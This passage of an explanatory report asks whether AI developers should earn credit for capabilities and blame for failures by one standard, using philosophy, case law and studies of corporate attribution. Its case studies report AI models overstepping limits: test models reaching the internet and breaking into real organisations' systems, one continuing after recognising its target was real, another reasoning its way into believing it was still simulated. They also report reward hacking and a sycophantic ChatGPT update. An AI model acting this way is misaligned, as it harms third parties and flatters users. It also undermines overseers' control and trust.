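# Credit for AI capabilities and blame for AI failures: should one standard govern both?

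## What credit, blame and control mean

Giving a person or organisation credit or blame means holding them responsible for a good or bad outcome. Both can be disputed in artificial intelligence (AI) because a company that trains an AI model does not write out in advance what the model will do.

Two announcements from 2026 illustrate the dispute. On May 20 OpenAI (2026), the company behind ChatGPT, reported that "an internal OpenAI model" had disproved a conjecture in geometry. The mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. The model found arrangements with many more pairs, and OpenAI called this "our new result". In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described how models being tested had escaped their isolation from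 the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company took the incident as evidence that AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". In a technical report published the same day, OpenAI (2026) called the models' actions "unintended" and "a byproduct" of their attempts to solve the tests.

No human directed the steps of the proof either. OpenAI said that the model was a general-purpose one, not trained specifically for mathematics, and that it had solved the problem autonomously. Staff did give it the Erdős problem, though, whereas nobody asked the other models to break into Hugging Face. Does that difference justify claiming the proof and disowning the break-in? This report uses "the asymmetry" to mean developers' practice of claiming credit for a model's capabilities while disowning its failures. Two quotations do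 not show that the practice is general, and OpenAI also wrote in August that weaknesses in its own response had contributed to the incident.

### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

A person is causally responsible for an outcome if something they did helped to bring it about. Moral responsibility, which makes praise or blame appropriate, requires more. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that they deserve blame for it.

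Legal responsibility is a duty to answer for harm before a court, usually by paying for it. It often depends on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm, and it can fall on someone who was not present. The Supreme Court of California's *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011) concerned a truck driver who had stopped for a snack beside a freeway, in an area meant only for emergency parking. Another motorist, Adelelmo Cabral, veered off the road, hit the parked trailer and died. A jury put 90 percent of the fault on Cabral and 10 percent on the truck driver, whose employer faced a net award of $475,298. People rarely divide moral blame into percentages or transfer it from an employee to a company so easily.

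A model's actions are at least one causal step away from the people who trained it, so a developer's responsibility for them has to derive from something the developer did earlier. Under the philosopher Carolina Sartorio's principle for such cases, an agent who is responsible for X is also responsible for Y if X causes Y and the agent meets the relevant conditions of knowledge. For a developer, X can be a decision about training or testing, and the principle has the same form whether Y is a proof or a break-in.

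Some philosophers argue that people are never responsible for outcomes, because outcomes depend partly on luck. An assassin whose bullet hits a passing bird instead of its target seems no better a person than one who kills. By the same reasoning, two companies that ran equally careless tests would deserve equal blame even if only one test led to a break-in. Andrew Khoury takes this view and holds that people are blameworthy only for their acts of will.

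### Credit and blame

Praise is a response to behaviour that is right or good, and blame is a response to behaviour that is wrong or bad. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a minor wrong can earn blame, while minimally decent behaviour seems too little to earn praise. Blame also tends to expose a person to sanctions, which is one reason philosophers have written far more about it. Philosophers also debate whether praise and blame require the same capacities in the person judged.

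Credit for a proof, unlike moral praise, recognises skill, and it raises questions of priority and contribution that have little to do with virtue. Mathematicians had a dispute over such credit in September 2026, concerning one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem* reports that OpenAI started work on the open prize problems after hearing rumours that two had been solved. OpenAI later realised that the rumours were about Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the rival developer Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. Its announcement of a solution then drew attention to who should get the credit.

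### Control and knowledge

Most accounts of responsibility set the same two conditions for praise and blame: control over what one does and knowledge of what one is doing. *Responsibility without consciousness* (Lacey, 2015) traces this idea back at least to Aristotle, as the capacities to grasp the relevant considerations and to direct one's own behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions because it splits control into a causal connection to the outcome and the freedom to act otherwise.

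A company's control over an outcome can be understood as how much its choices change the probability of that outcome, whether or not the company intends it. For a company, this notion is more useful than free will, the subject of much of the philosophical work on control. A developer can make it more likely that some open problem will be solved by training a stronger reasoning model, or that misbehaviour will go unnoticed by leaving its monitoring software off during a test.

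Control in this sense is hard to judge from successes alone. In August 2026, Willison (2026), who blogs about software and AI, discussed OpenAI's use of "an internal version of Astra, our next major model" to solve ten mathematical problems, at a claimed cost of less than $2,000 each. Willison noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without solving them. Ten solutions from ten attempts would show much more control over the outcome than ten from several thousand.

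The knowledge condition is more contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) discusses the case of John, who presses a wall button and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. The excuse weakens if he had thrown away the operating booklet unread or ignored a sign above the button. The philosopher Holly Smith calls this kind of earlier lapse a "benighting act", because it leaves a person ignorant of the wrong they go on to do.

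Philosophers disagree about when a person is to blame for a "benighting" act, one that leaves them ignorant of something they later need to know. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen trace all blame to a moment when the person knowingly did wrong, so on their view a great many people who act in ignorance are blameless. Critics object that people could then avoid blame simply by not thinking about whether their actions are wrong. Many of these critics ask what the person could and should have known. If a developer skipped a safety test, the choice between these views may decide whether it is to blame. Zimmerman would look for somebody who knew at the time that skipping the test was wrong, while for his critics it could be enough that a careful developer would have run it.

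### Foreseeing a kind of harm and foreseeing an instance

Suppose John did know that Mary was on the treadmill. To blame him for a broken arm, Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas require that he foresaw that specific injury, while John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini require only that he foresaw somebody might get hurt. The difference matters for AI because a developer can often expect a type of misbehaviour without knowing when it will occur or what form it will take.

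Courts have had to answer this question to decide who pays. *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) arose from an accident in Edinburgh in 1958. Post Office workmen went for tea and left an open manhole under a tent, with lighted paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy playing there knocked a lamp into the hole. Paraffin vapour exploded, and the boy was terribly burned. The Scottish courts rejected the claim because experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, allowed the boy's appeal. Lord Reid reasoned that burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps within reach of children, and that the lamp was "a known source of danger" even though it had behaved unpredictably.

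Lord Reid left room for a defence. If a new and unexpected factor had intervened, such as a ceiling falling on a tea urn so that people nearby were scalded, that factor might count as the cause instead of the defendant's carelessness. The result also depends a good deal on how finely one describes the harm. On the same facts, Lord Sorn, one of the Scottish judges, thought an explosion different in kind from the foreseeable accidents, while Lord Jenkins, in the House of Lords, thought the line between burning and exploding too fine to accept.

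In *Cabral*, the Supreme Court of California divided the question between judge and jury. The judge first decides whether a defendant owed any duty of care, considering a whole "category of negligent conduct" and the "kind of harm" it tends to produce. The jury then decides whether the defendant acted carelessly on the particular facts, and may consider how likely the injury was. A foreseeable kind of harm is therefore enough to establish a duty of care, but it does not prove negligence.

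The distinction applies to good outcomes too. OpenAI could reasonably expect a strong reasoning model to solve one of the many open problems Erdős left. It had much less reason to expect the model to disprove this particular conjecture using algebraic number theory, which specialists had not thought relevant to the problem.

### How a model is made

In this report, the developer trains a model, the deployer offers it in a product, and the user operates it. One company often fills more than one of these roles. For example, OpenAI was both developer and user when it tested its own models in July.

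A developer chooses the text, images or other records used to train a model, but does not choose which patterns the model learns from them, and discovers those later. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, gives the example of a medical model trained on chest X-rays. The model learned to predict disease from watermarks that identified the hospital, and made little use of the patient's anatomy.

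The next step is to choose a training objective, a formula that defines good performance. A language model's first objective is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the model continues "to be or not to" with "the", the formula returns a large error, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make "be" more likely. Repeating these adjustments over an enormous amount of text produces a system that can continue almost any passage. The developer picks the formula and the amount of computing power, but nobody sets the internal numbers by hand, and people have to test the finished model to find out what it can do.

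A model at this stage is poor at refusing harmful requests and at working through problems, so developers train it further. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from people who rate the answers or from a program that checks them. The developer decides what to reward, but has to observe how the learned behaviour carries over to other situations. In April 2025, changes at this stage made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew that version and revised the training objective.

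Developers find such things out by testing, and they choose which tasks to set, how long to let the model work, and which protections to leave on. OpenAI ran its July tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, because it wanted to learn what the models could do. Staff saw that a related kind of cheating had been increasing during training only when they reviewed the records after the incident.

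Safeguards are the parts of the system around the model, such as standing instructions, filters, monitoring software and sandboxes (isolated computers in which a model can act without affecting anything outside). They can greatly change how a model behaves. Users of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, noticed that it would not criticise China's ruling party, but CSET reports that the refusals disappeared when people ran the bare model on their own machines. Switching a safeguard on is about as direct a choice as a developer makes, but the developer has to test how well it will withstand persistent attempts by a model or user to get around it.

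At release, the developer decides who gets access and on what terms. After that, deployers add their own instructions, and users supply requests that nobody at the developer has seen. An odd message early in a conversation can alter the answers many turns later. The developer can watch for trouble and withdraw a model it runs on its own computers, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic version of ChatGPT. It cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

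### Emergent behaviour and reward hacking

Developers and researchers call a behaviour emergent when it appears in a trained model although nobody specifically designed it or trained for it. In April 2026, for example, GPT models began mentioning goblins unusually often, which CSET attributes to two processes in their later training acting together. The proof about unit distances also fits the definition, so the word covers achievements as well as failures.

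The term describes how a behaviour came about, not whether anyone could have foreseen it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes both the new capabilities of general-purpose models and their behaviour as often hard to predict, "even for developers". If being hard to predict weakens blame for the behaviour, it is not obvious why it should leave credit for the capabilities intact.

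Reward hacking means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. In a well-known case from about ten years ago, researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game in which hitting targets earned points. The program learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the course. The designers had not chosen this behavior, but they had chosen the points that rewarded it. The circling was also a kind of skill, and the same training that made the program good at scoring made it bad at racing. This makes it awkward to credit the designers for the program's scoring but excuse them for its failure to race.

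### Five positions on credit and blame

Four of the main positions differ over whether developers deserve credit for what their models can do and blame for what goes wrong.

| | Developers deserve blame for failures | Developers deserve little or no blame for failures |
|---|---|---|
| Developers deserve credit for capabilities | One standard for both: the same degree of control and foresight earns either | More control over capabilities than over failures: developers aim at capabilities and test for them, while failures escape them |
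| Developers deserve little or no credit for capabilities | Blame easier to earn than credit: carelessness is enough for blame, while credit takes a real contribution | No one to credit or blame: nobody had enough control or knowledge for either |

The asymmetry belongs in the top right cell. The credit–blame asymmetry thesis, a philosophical claim with a confusingly similar name, describes the opposite pattern and belongs in the bottom left cell. Most defenders of these views treat credit and blame as matters of degree, so someone who believes that developers control capabilities better than failures may still blame them for a reckless release.

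The bottom right cell draws on the idea of a responsibility gap, a harm caused by a machine for which no person seems fairly to blame. A responsibility gap is easy to confuse with the problem of many hands, in which so many people contributed to a harm that it is hard to tell who should answer for it. The Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s, gave six patients massive overdoses after software errors, inadequate testing and poor follow-up of accident reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a case of many hands, and adds that many of the people involved in such cases could have acted differently.

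A fifth position separates payment from blame, so it does not fit in the table. Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm without proof of fault, so a developer could owe compensation even if nobody there had done anything wrong. *Faultless responsibility*, by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, borrows from that legal idea for harms and benefits that arise from networks of people and programs. Floridi would by default assign full moral responsibility to everyone in the network who helped cause the result, whatever they intended, but would allow exceptions in particular cases. Since the results may be good or evil, his rule, unlike a duty to pay compensation, would share out credit as widely as blame.

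## How AI companies explain their successes and failures

An attribution is an explanation of what caused an outcome. Psychologists call attributions self-serving when people credit good results to their own actions and blame bad ones on outside causes. Researchers found this pattern in companies long before commercial chatbots existed, mostly by reading chief executives' annual letters to shareholders. These letters are useful for comparison because companies publish them in both good and bad years.

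### Letters to shareholders

James Bettman and Barton Weitz (1983), in *Attributions in the Board Room*, studied the letters in 181 annual reports. For each explanation of a result, they recorded whether the cause was inside or outside the company, lasting or temporary, and within management's control or not. Companies cited outside, temporary and uncontrollable causes more often for bad results than for good ones.

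Barry Staw, Pamela McKechnie and Sheila Puffer (1983), in *The Justification of Organizational Performance*, analysed letters from 81 corporations and also found self-serving explanations. The share prices of companies that used them tended to improve afterwards. Staw and colleagues took this as a sign that investors found the explanations convincing. It might also mean that managers who sounded confident had good reason to expect a recovery.

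Gerald Salancik and James Meindl (1984), in *Corporate Attributions as Strategic Illusions of Management Control*, used 18 years of letters from 18 American companies to compare steady performers with erratic ones. Managers of erratic companies claimed responsibility for both good and bad results more often than managers of steady companies did, even though they had less control over those results. When they did blame outside events, they tended to announce a remedy too, such as a change of executives. Salancik and Meindl concluded that these managers accepted blame to look in control.

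Companies may also benefit financially from accepting blame. Fiona Lee, Christopher Peterson and Larissa Tiedens found in *Mea Culpa* (2004) that companies that attributed bad results to causes they could control had higher share prices a year later. An admission of fault on its own is therefore weak evidence of candour.

Researchers disagree about why companies explain themselves this way. Managers may be biased and sincerely believe what they write, or they may know better and be trying to make the company look good. But the pattern could also arise without distortion, because managers plan for success and know their own plans better than anything else. They can point to the decisions behind a plan that worked, but when a result departs from the plan, they look for something they had not planned for. Bettman and Weitz tested the motivational explanation against the informational one and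 found clear support for neither.

Investors do not seem to take such explanations on trust. Michael Kimbrough and Isabel Yanyan Wang (2014), in *Are Seemingly Self-Serving Attributions in Earnings Press Releases Plausible?*, studied how share prices moved when companies explained their earnings. When a company blamed outside events for poor earnings, investors punished it less if many others in its industry had also reported bad news. When a company credited itself for good earnings, they rewarded it more if its competitors were struggling. The same check works for AI developers, since an outside cause of one developer's failure should also have caused trouble for others exposed to it.

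### Responses to a crisis

Letters to shareholders cover a whole year, but most statements AI developers make about failures respond to a single event. In *Protecting Organization Reputations During a Crisis* (2007), the crisis communication researcher W. Timothy Coombs sorted such events into three groups by how much responsibility the public is likely to assign to the organisation. In the first group, which includes natural disasters and product tampering, the organisation is a victim. The second group is accidents, and the third is events the organisation could have prevented.

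Coombs also sorted the ways organisations respond to a crisis. An organisation can deny responsibility, which includes scapegoating someone else. It can diminish the crisis by claiming that it meant no harm, that it could not control what happened, or that the damage was less serious than it seemed. It can try to rebuild its reputation with an apology or compensation. It can also add reminders of its past good work to any of these responses. Coombs advises organisations to accept more responsibility the more the public is likely to blame them.

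In his scheme, harm from a technical error counts as an accident, while the same harm from human error counts as preventable. AI developers' statements often describe failures that could fit either category. In 2026, for example, several companies used the word "misconfiguration", which refers to a technical fault in a system that a person configured.

### Four questions to ask about a statement

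Four questions help to compare what a developer writes about a success with what it writes about a failure:

- Who or what is the grammatical subject? "We improved the model" presents the company as acting, and "the model found a way out" does not.
- Is the cause inside the company? A developer can point to its own decisions, or to a contractor, a user or a stranger's website.
- Was it a one-off? An isolated slip reflects less on the company than a fault that keeps coming back.
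- Was it foreseeable, and if so, could the company have expected only this kind of event or this very instance?

The best way to compare how a developer explains success and failure is to look at its statements about similar projects, some that went well and some that went badly. If the developer takes credit for the successes but blames others for the failures, its explanations are asymmetric. They may still be true, since a contractor can be at fault.

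### A sycophantic update to ChatGPT

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote "We updated GPT-4o today", referring to the model then behind ChatGPT, and said the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users soon complained of flattery. On April 27, Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic. He made "we" the subject when he announced the update but "updates" the subject when he described the problem, although he added that "we" were working on fixes.

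OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), is much more direct. The company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery. Automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

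In this account, OpenAI attributes the failure to a decision its own people made against a warning. It also partly concedes that the failure was foreseeable, since it wrote that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while but had no test for it before release. Salancik and Meindl might point out that the admission came with a list of improvements, which made the company look in control. The admission is still informative, because OpenAI volunteered the detail about the testers, which outsiders could hardly have discovered.

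### xAI's accounts of Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has had to explain several failures of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. In February 2025 users discovered that Grok's standing instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". In May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" to the chatbot's instructions, which it said had broken company policy.

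Both explanations trace the cause to someone inside the company while separating the company from that person. Each sounds like a one-off on its own, but together they show that twice in three months somebody at xAI changed what Grok told the public without effective review. xAI conceded part of this in May, when it said that the change had bypassed its review process and promised further checks.

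In July 2025, xAI announced a success and explained a failure within days of each other. On July 4 Musk wrote, "We have improved @Grok significantly." On July 8 Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The next day xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, as "the most intelligent model in the world". On July 12 it apologised for the chatbot's "horrific behavior" and blamed "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", which it said was independent of the underlying language model. The faulty code was live for 16 hours and included an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

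xAI said that "we" had improved Grok but blamed "an update" for spoiling it. It also separated the failure from the model it was advertising that week. That distinction may well be technically accurate, but a developer controls the instructions it writes for a model much more directly than what the model learns in training. This explanation therefore protects the model's reputation but makes the company more responsible for the failure.

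### OpenAI's mathematical results

OpenAI's 2026 mathematics announcements show how a company claims credit and how outsiders contest those claims. In early August, OpenAI published the ten results that Willison discusses. Its press release said the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Howlett's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that specialists disagreed about two of the most exciting ones.

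One of these proofs improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fill a space of a thousand or more dimensions. Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, said that the proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper he co-wrote, and that OpenAI had presented the argument as its own. The other proof settled an old question in group theory by combining ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote both papers, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

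Miller thought the omissions were systematic and spoke of research misconduct. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, said OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas in the paper itself, and he blamed "the big PR machine" for the exaggeration. OpenAI later corrected its press release. The episode fits self-serving attribution, since the first version left out other people's contributions to a success. If Fournier-Facio is right, though, OpenAI's publicists and researchers explained the same result differently.

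The September dispute over a Millennium Prize problem concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop an infinite value in a finite time. OpenAI's model proved that it can. According to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, the company began work on September 1 and announced the proof a week later, after running about 10,000 AI agents at a cost in the "millions of dollars".

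Altman wrote of the rumours that had prompted the effort, "We were curious if ours could do it too." Buckmaster, who had been working with Alpöge on closely related research, publicly questioned whether OpenAI had followed a direction it had learned about from their work, and whether private material from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, had contributed. He also alleged that an OpenAI researcher had pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge works for Anthropic. OpenAI denied looking at either man's user data while pursuing the proof, and Altman wrote that the two approaches appeared different.

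The company conceded that it could not "rule out" that de-identified data (records stripped of details that show whose they are) from the two men's use of its products had "helped improve our models", although it thought this unlikely. A developer that trains a model on an enormous amount of text cannot easily tell which parts of it contributed to a proof. Developers mention the same difficulty when they explain failures, and in this case it weakened a claim to credit.

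OpenAI changed its approach in October, when it released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said it had followed advice from an independent group of mathematicians and promised better citations. It also published statistics on how many problems the model had attempted, which Willison had found missing in August. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the number at about 4,000 in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), which means the model solved or made progress on roughly 9 percent of the problems it attempted.

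OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error (a plus where there should be a minus, or the reverse), as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). This explanation identifies the flaw in the mathematics, but not whether OpenAI should have caught it before publishing. Three is a small proportion of 722, and mathematicians also withdraw papers for such reasons. With this many manuscripts, OpenAI could expect some such errors without knowing which papers contained them.

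In these announcements, OpenAI attributed both successes and failures to its models. It described the October results as "produced by an internal frontier model", and it wrote in its first notice about the Hugging Face break-in that the models had "identified and chained vulnerabilities". The asymmetry is in the surrounding sentences, where OpenAI presented the proofs as its own progress and the Navier–Stokes result as evidence of how fast its systems were improving.

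### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States must first publish a prospectus that both promotes the business and lists what could go wrong with it. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, Anthropic therefore told the same readers on the same day what its technology might achieve and what harm it might do, which makes the two accounts easy to compare.

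In a letter to prospective shareholders, Anthropic's founders wrote, "To build AI is to harness cognition itself" (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). They described the company as founded largely to help the world enjoy AI's benefits "and avoid its dangers". Elsewhere in the prospectus, Anthropic wrote that for the first time "intelligence is something humans can build" (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*).

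The builders are less visible in the risk factors, the part of a prospectus that lists dangers to the investment. Anthropic warned there that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", which presents the systems, rather than the people who build them, as the source of harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, only briefly and in the passive voice. The passages ABC News quoted support this complaint. "Concerns have been raised", Anthropic wrote, that advanced AI could be catastrophic "if not developed, deployed, and operated with appropriate safeguards". Anthropic did not say there who would develop it, although the concerns came partly from its own staff.

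Other passages count against a simple reading. Anthropic also made AI the subject of hopeful sentences, and said the benefits depend on the technology being "managed well". Its list of possible causes of harmful actions included "errors in objective specification", which would be the developer's own errors. It also admitted that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people had already got around them, so it can't call the next such failure a one-off.

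The contrast is clearer in the company's plans to automate its own research. Mowshowitz reads the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not manage this. Ortutay reports that, in the risk factors, Anthropic says the same process could take AI "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a related warning that it could leave models "operating outside of our intended controls". Investors thus read about a process Anthropic is choosing to pursue as a strategy in one place and as a hazard in another.

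The risk factors are weak evidence of either candour or evasion, because securities law requires companies to disclose such dangers, and a warning helps a company if shareholders later complain that it hid something. Still, Anthropic wrote far more than companies usually do to meet this requirement. Its risk factors ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, had the second-highest count among the technology companies compared, at 50,400. The extra length could reflect greater candour, but it could also reflect more dangerous products or more cautious lawyers.

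A company can hardly describe a danger to investors and later call it unforeseeable. Anthropic recognized this problem in its prospectus. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) quotes a warning that the company's public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". The prospectus shows that Anthropic foresaw certain kinds of harm, such as models acting outside its controls or criminals using them for cyberattacks. It does not show that the company could have foreseen any particular incident, and still less that it was careless.

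### Test incidents and an outside contractor

In the summer of 2026 three developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests set up by the same contractor, Irregular. The tests required a model to break into imaginary computers and find a hidden piece of information. The developers' statements about the incidents can be compared almost line by line.

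Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", a contractor, for giving its model access to the internet, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). The model then "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", and Meta added that this resembled incidents at other companies. The Information, a technology news site, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Meta had promoted it as its most capable model for coding and for acting on a user's behalf, but blamed the contractor when the model's skill at acting independently did damage. This comes close to what Coombs calls scapegoating, a label that applies whether or not the accusation is fair.

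OpenAI wrote that Irregular had notified it of an incident and that "a misconfiguration in the testing environment" had let its models reach the internet. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) adds that the model compromised a website that happened to share a name with the imaginary target.

Irregular answered that all this was "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed. It stressed that no model had escaped from a closed environment or done anything sophisticated. Martin points out that this account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that one of its models went to "extensive lengths" to carry out an attack. Irregular would not say whether the problem had affected any of its other clients.

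Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is the longest of the first statements and the hardest to classify. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, which it said was untrue "due to a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". It judged the incidents closer to an "operational failure" than to a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends). But it also listed steps it could have taken itself, such as checking the connections beforehand and watching the tests as they ran, and said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

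Anthropic linked the "as if" to the blameless postmortem, in which engineers examine an accident without looking for a culprit so that people will report mistakes freely. In the sentence, Anthropic commits to fixing everything within its reach, but it does not say that it alone was at fault. Just before that, it said that many factors had contributed.

The contractor explanation does well by the standard that investors in Kimbrough and Wang's study applied. Three developers worked with Irregular and all three had the same trouble, so the contractor's set-up was probably the cause of the internet access. That explains how the models got online, but not what they did there.

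Anthropic's three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected as much but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautioned that these were separate incidents, not a controlled comparison, but all three models were wrongly connected to the internet, so the connection alone cannot explain why only one stopped. Some of the difference probably came from how Anthropic had made them. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions in that test too.

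Within a month, Anthropic's own explanation also placed more of the cause inside the company. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, the company blamed a failure of operational security and "two alignment issues". One was motivated reasoning, meaning that the models may have interpreted the evidence so as to keep believing in the simulation. The other was a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The company added that it had described both in earlier reports on its models, thereby acknowledging that it had known about this kind of behaviour.

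Anthropic also traced part of the problem to training. By spring 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and a review flagged more than 10 percent of those in use for faults such as allowing reward hacking. Human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the automatic warnings. Anthropic suspected that its investment in checking had prevented worse incidents, "and conversely that the imperfections in these efforts may have contributed" to those that happened.

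That sentence is about as close as any developer has come to using one standard, because the company gets credit where its work succeeded and blame where the same work fell short. The claim is also convenient for the company, since nobody can observe the worse incidents that did not happen. Anthropic offered some evidence for its claim. It deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty tasks and found that the model behaved worse in simulated break-ins than Anthropic's public models.

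Harmful runs were rare, but the fault behind them persisted, so whether the incidents were one-offs depends on which of these one considers. In July, Anthropic found six harmful runs among 141,006, about one in 23,500. But four of the six affected one organisation, and the wrong connection had been open for months. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. All four occurred in tests built by the same partner. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

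### "Going rogue"

Journalists often describe such incidents as AI "going rogue". Ahmed (2026) argues in *'Going rogue'* that this suits the companies, because humans seem less responsible if the public thinks that models act autonomously. A rogue has broken away from the people they answered to, so the word implies that the model is at fault. Words such as "escape" and "hallucinate" have similar implications.

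Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, objected instead that the language makes AI harder to control. He said the agents in the Anthropic case "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". That is right about the assignment, since Anthropic had told its models to break into a target and had set no limits on where to look. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the company it was attacking was real, though nobody had told it to.

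AI companies have been less fond of the "going rogue" metaphor than Ahmed's argument suggests. In July Anthropic wrote that it had seen "no evidence" of a model pursuing a goal of its own, which is nearly the opposite of going rogue. Ortutay and ABC News used the phrase for the dangers in Anthropic's prospectus, but in the passages they quoted, the company wrote of misalignment and harmful actions. A developer can play down its responsibility either by saying that the model acted alone or by saying that it merely followed a faulty set-up, which puts the blame on whoever set it up.

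Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California, calls the second manoeuvre "accountability laundering". Speaking in Barcelona earlier in 2026, she described "a type of shell game" in which the designer, the deployer, the business customer and the end user might each be responsible, and "everyone can say, 'Well, we don't really know yet.'" People who launder accountability exploit the problem of many hands to avoid answering for a harm.

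The test incidents only partly match Crawford's description, which was not about Irregular. Meta pointed to Irregular, which would not discuss its other clients and pointed to an issue that Anthropic had already explained. Anthropic, by contrast, published its own failings and moved towards accepting more responsibility as it learned more. Martin asked all four companies whether the victims were considering legal action, and none answered.

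### How common the asymmetry is

Nobody appears to have examined AI developers' statements the way Bettman and Weitz examined letters to shareholders. The closest study, Zhang, Blodgett and Markl's *A natural language interface for everyday life* (2026), covers only the successes. It collected the web pages where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta describe their models, mainly models released in 2024 and 2025, and it quotes OpenAI's introduction of GPT-5 as "our smartest, fastest, most useful model yet". The researchers wanted to know what such language does in society, for instance how it presents poetry and cancer advice as interchangeable skills, and they did not compare it with the companies' explanations of failures.

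The evidence for the asymmetry consists of selected, well-known cases. The statements from Altman, xAI and Meta show that it exists, while OpenAI's account of sycophancy and Anthropic's statement of August 31 show that developers sometimes do the reverse. These cases do not show how common either practice is. To find out, researchers would have to assess every product announcement and incident statement from several developers over a fixed period by the same criteria. Even then, they would miss failures that a company never explained in public.

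## The case for judging credit and blame by one standard

A developer can explain its AI's capabilities and failures differently and be right about both, so comparing the explanations cannot settle whether the difference is fair. Judging that requires a standard for when a developer deserves credit or blame, and the simplest option is to use the same standard for both.

### The parity principle

According to the parity principle, an agent's responsibility for an outcome depends on how much control the agent had over it, what the agent knew or should have known, and how much the agent contributed to it. Whether the outcome is good or bad determines whether the agent deserves credit or blame, but does not affect how responsible the agent is.

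One can write control, the change that a developer's choices make to the probability of an outcome, as a difference:

control = P(outcome, given what the developer did) − P(outcome, given what it could have done instead)

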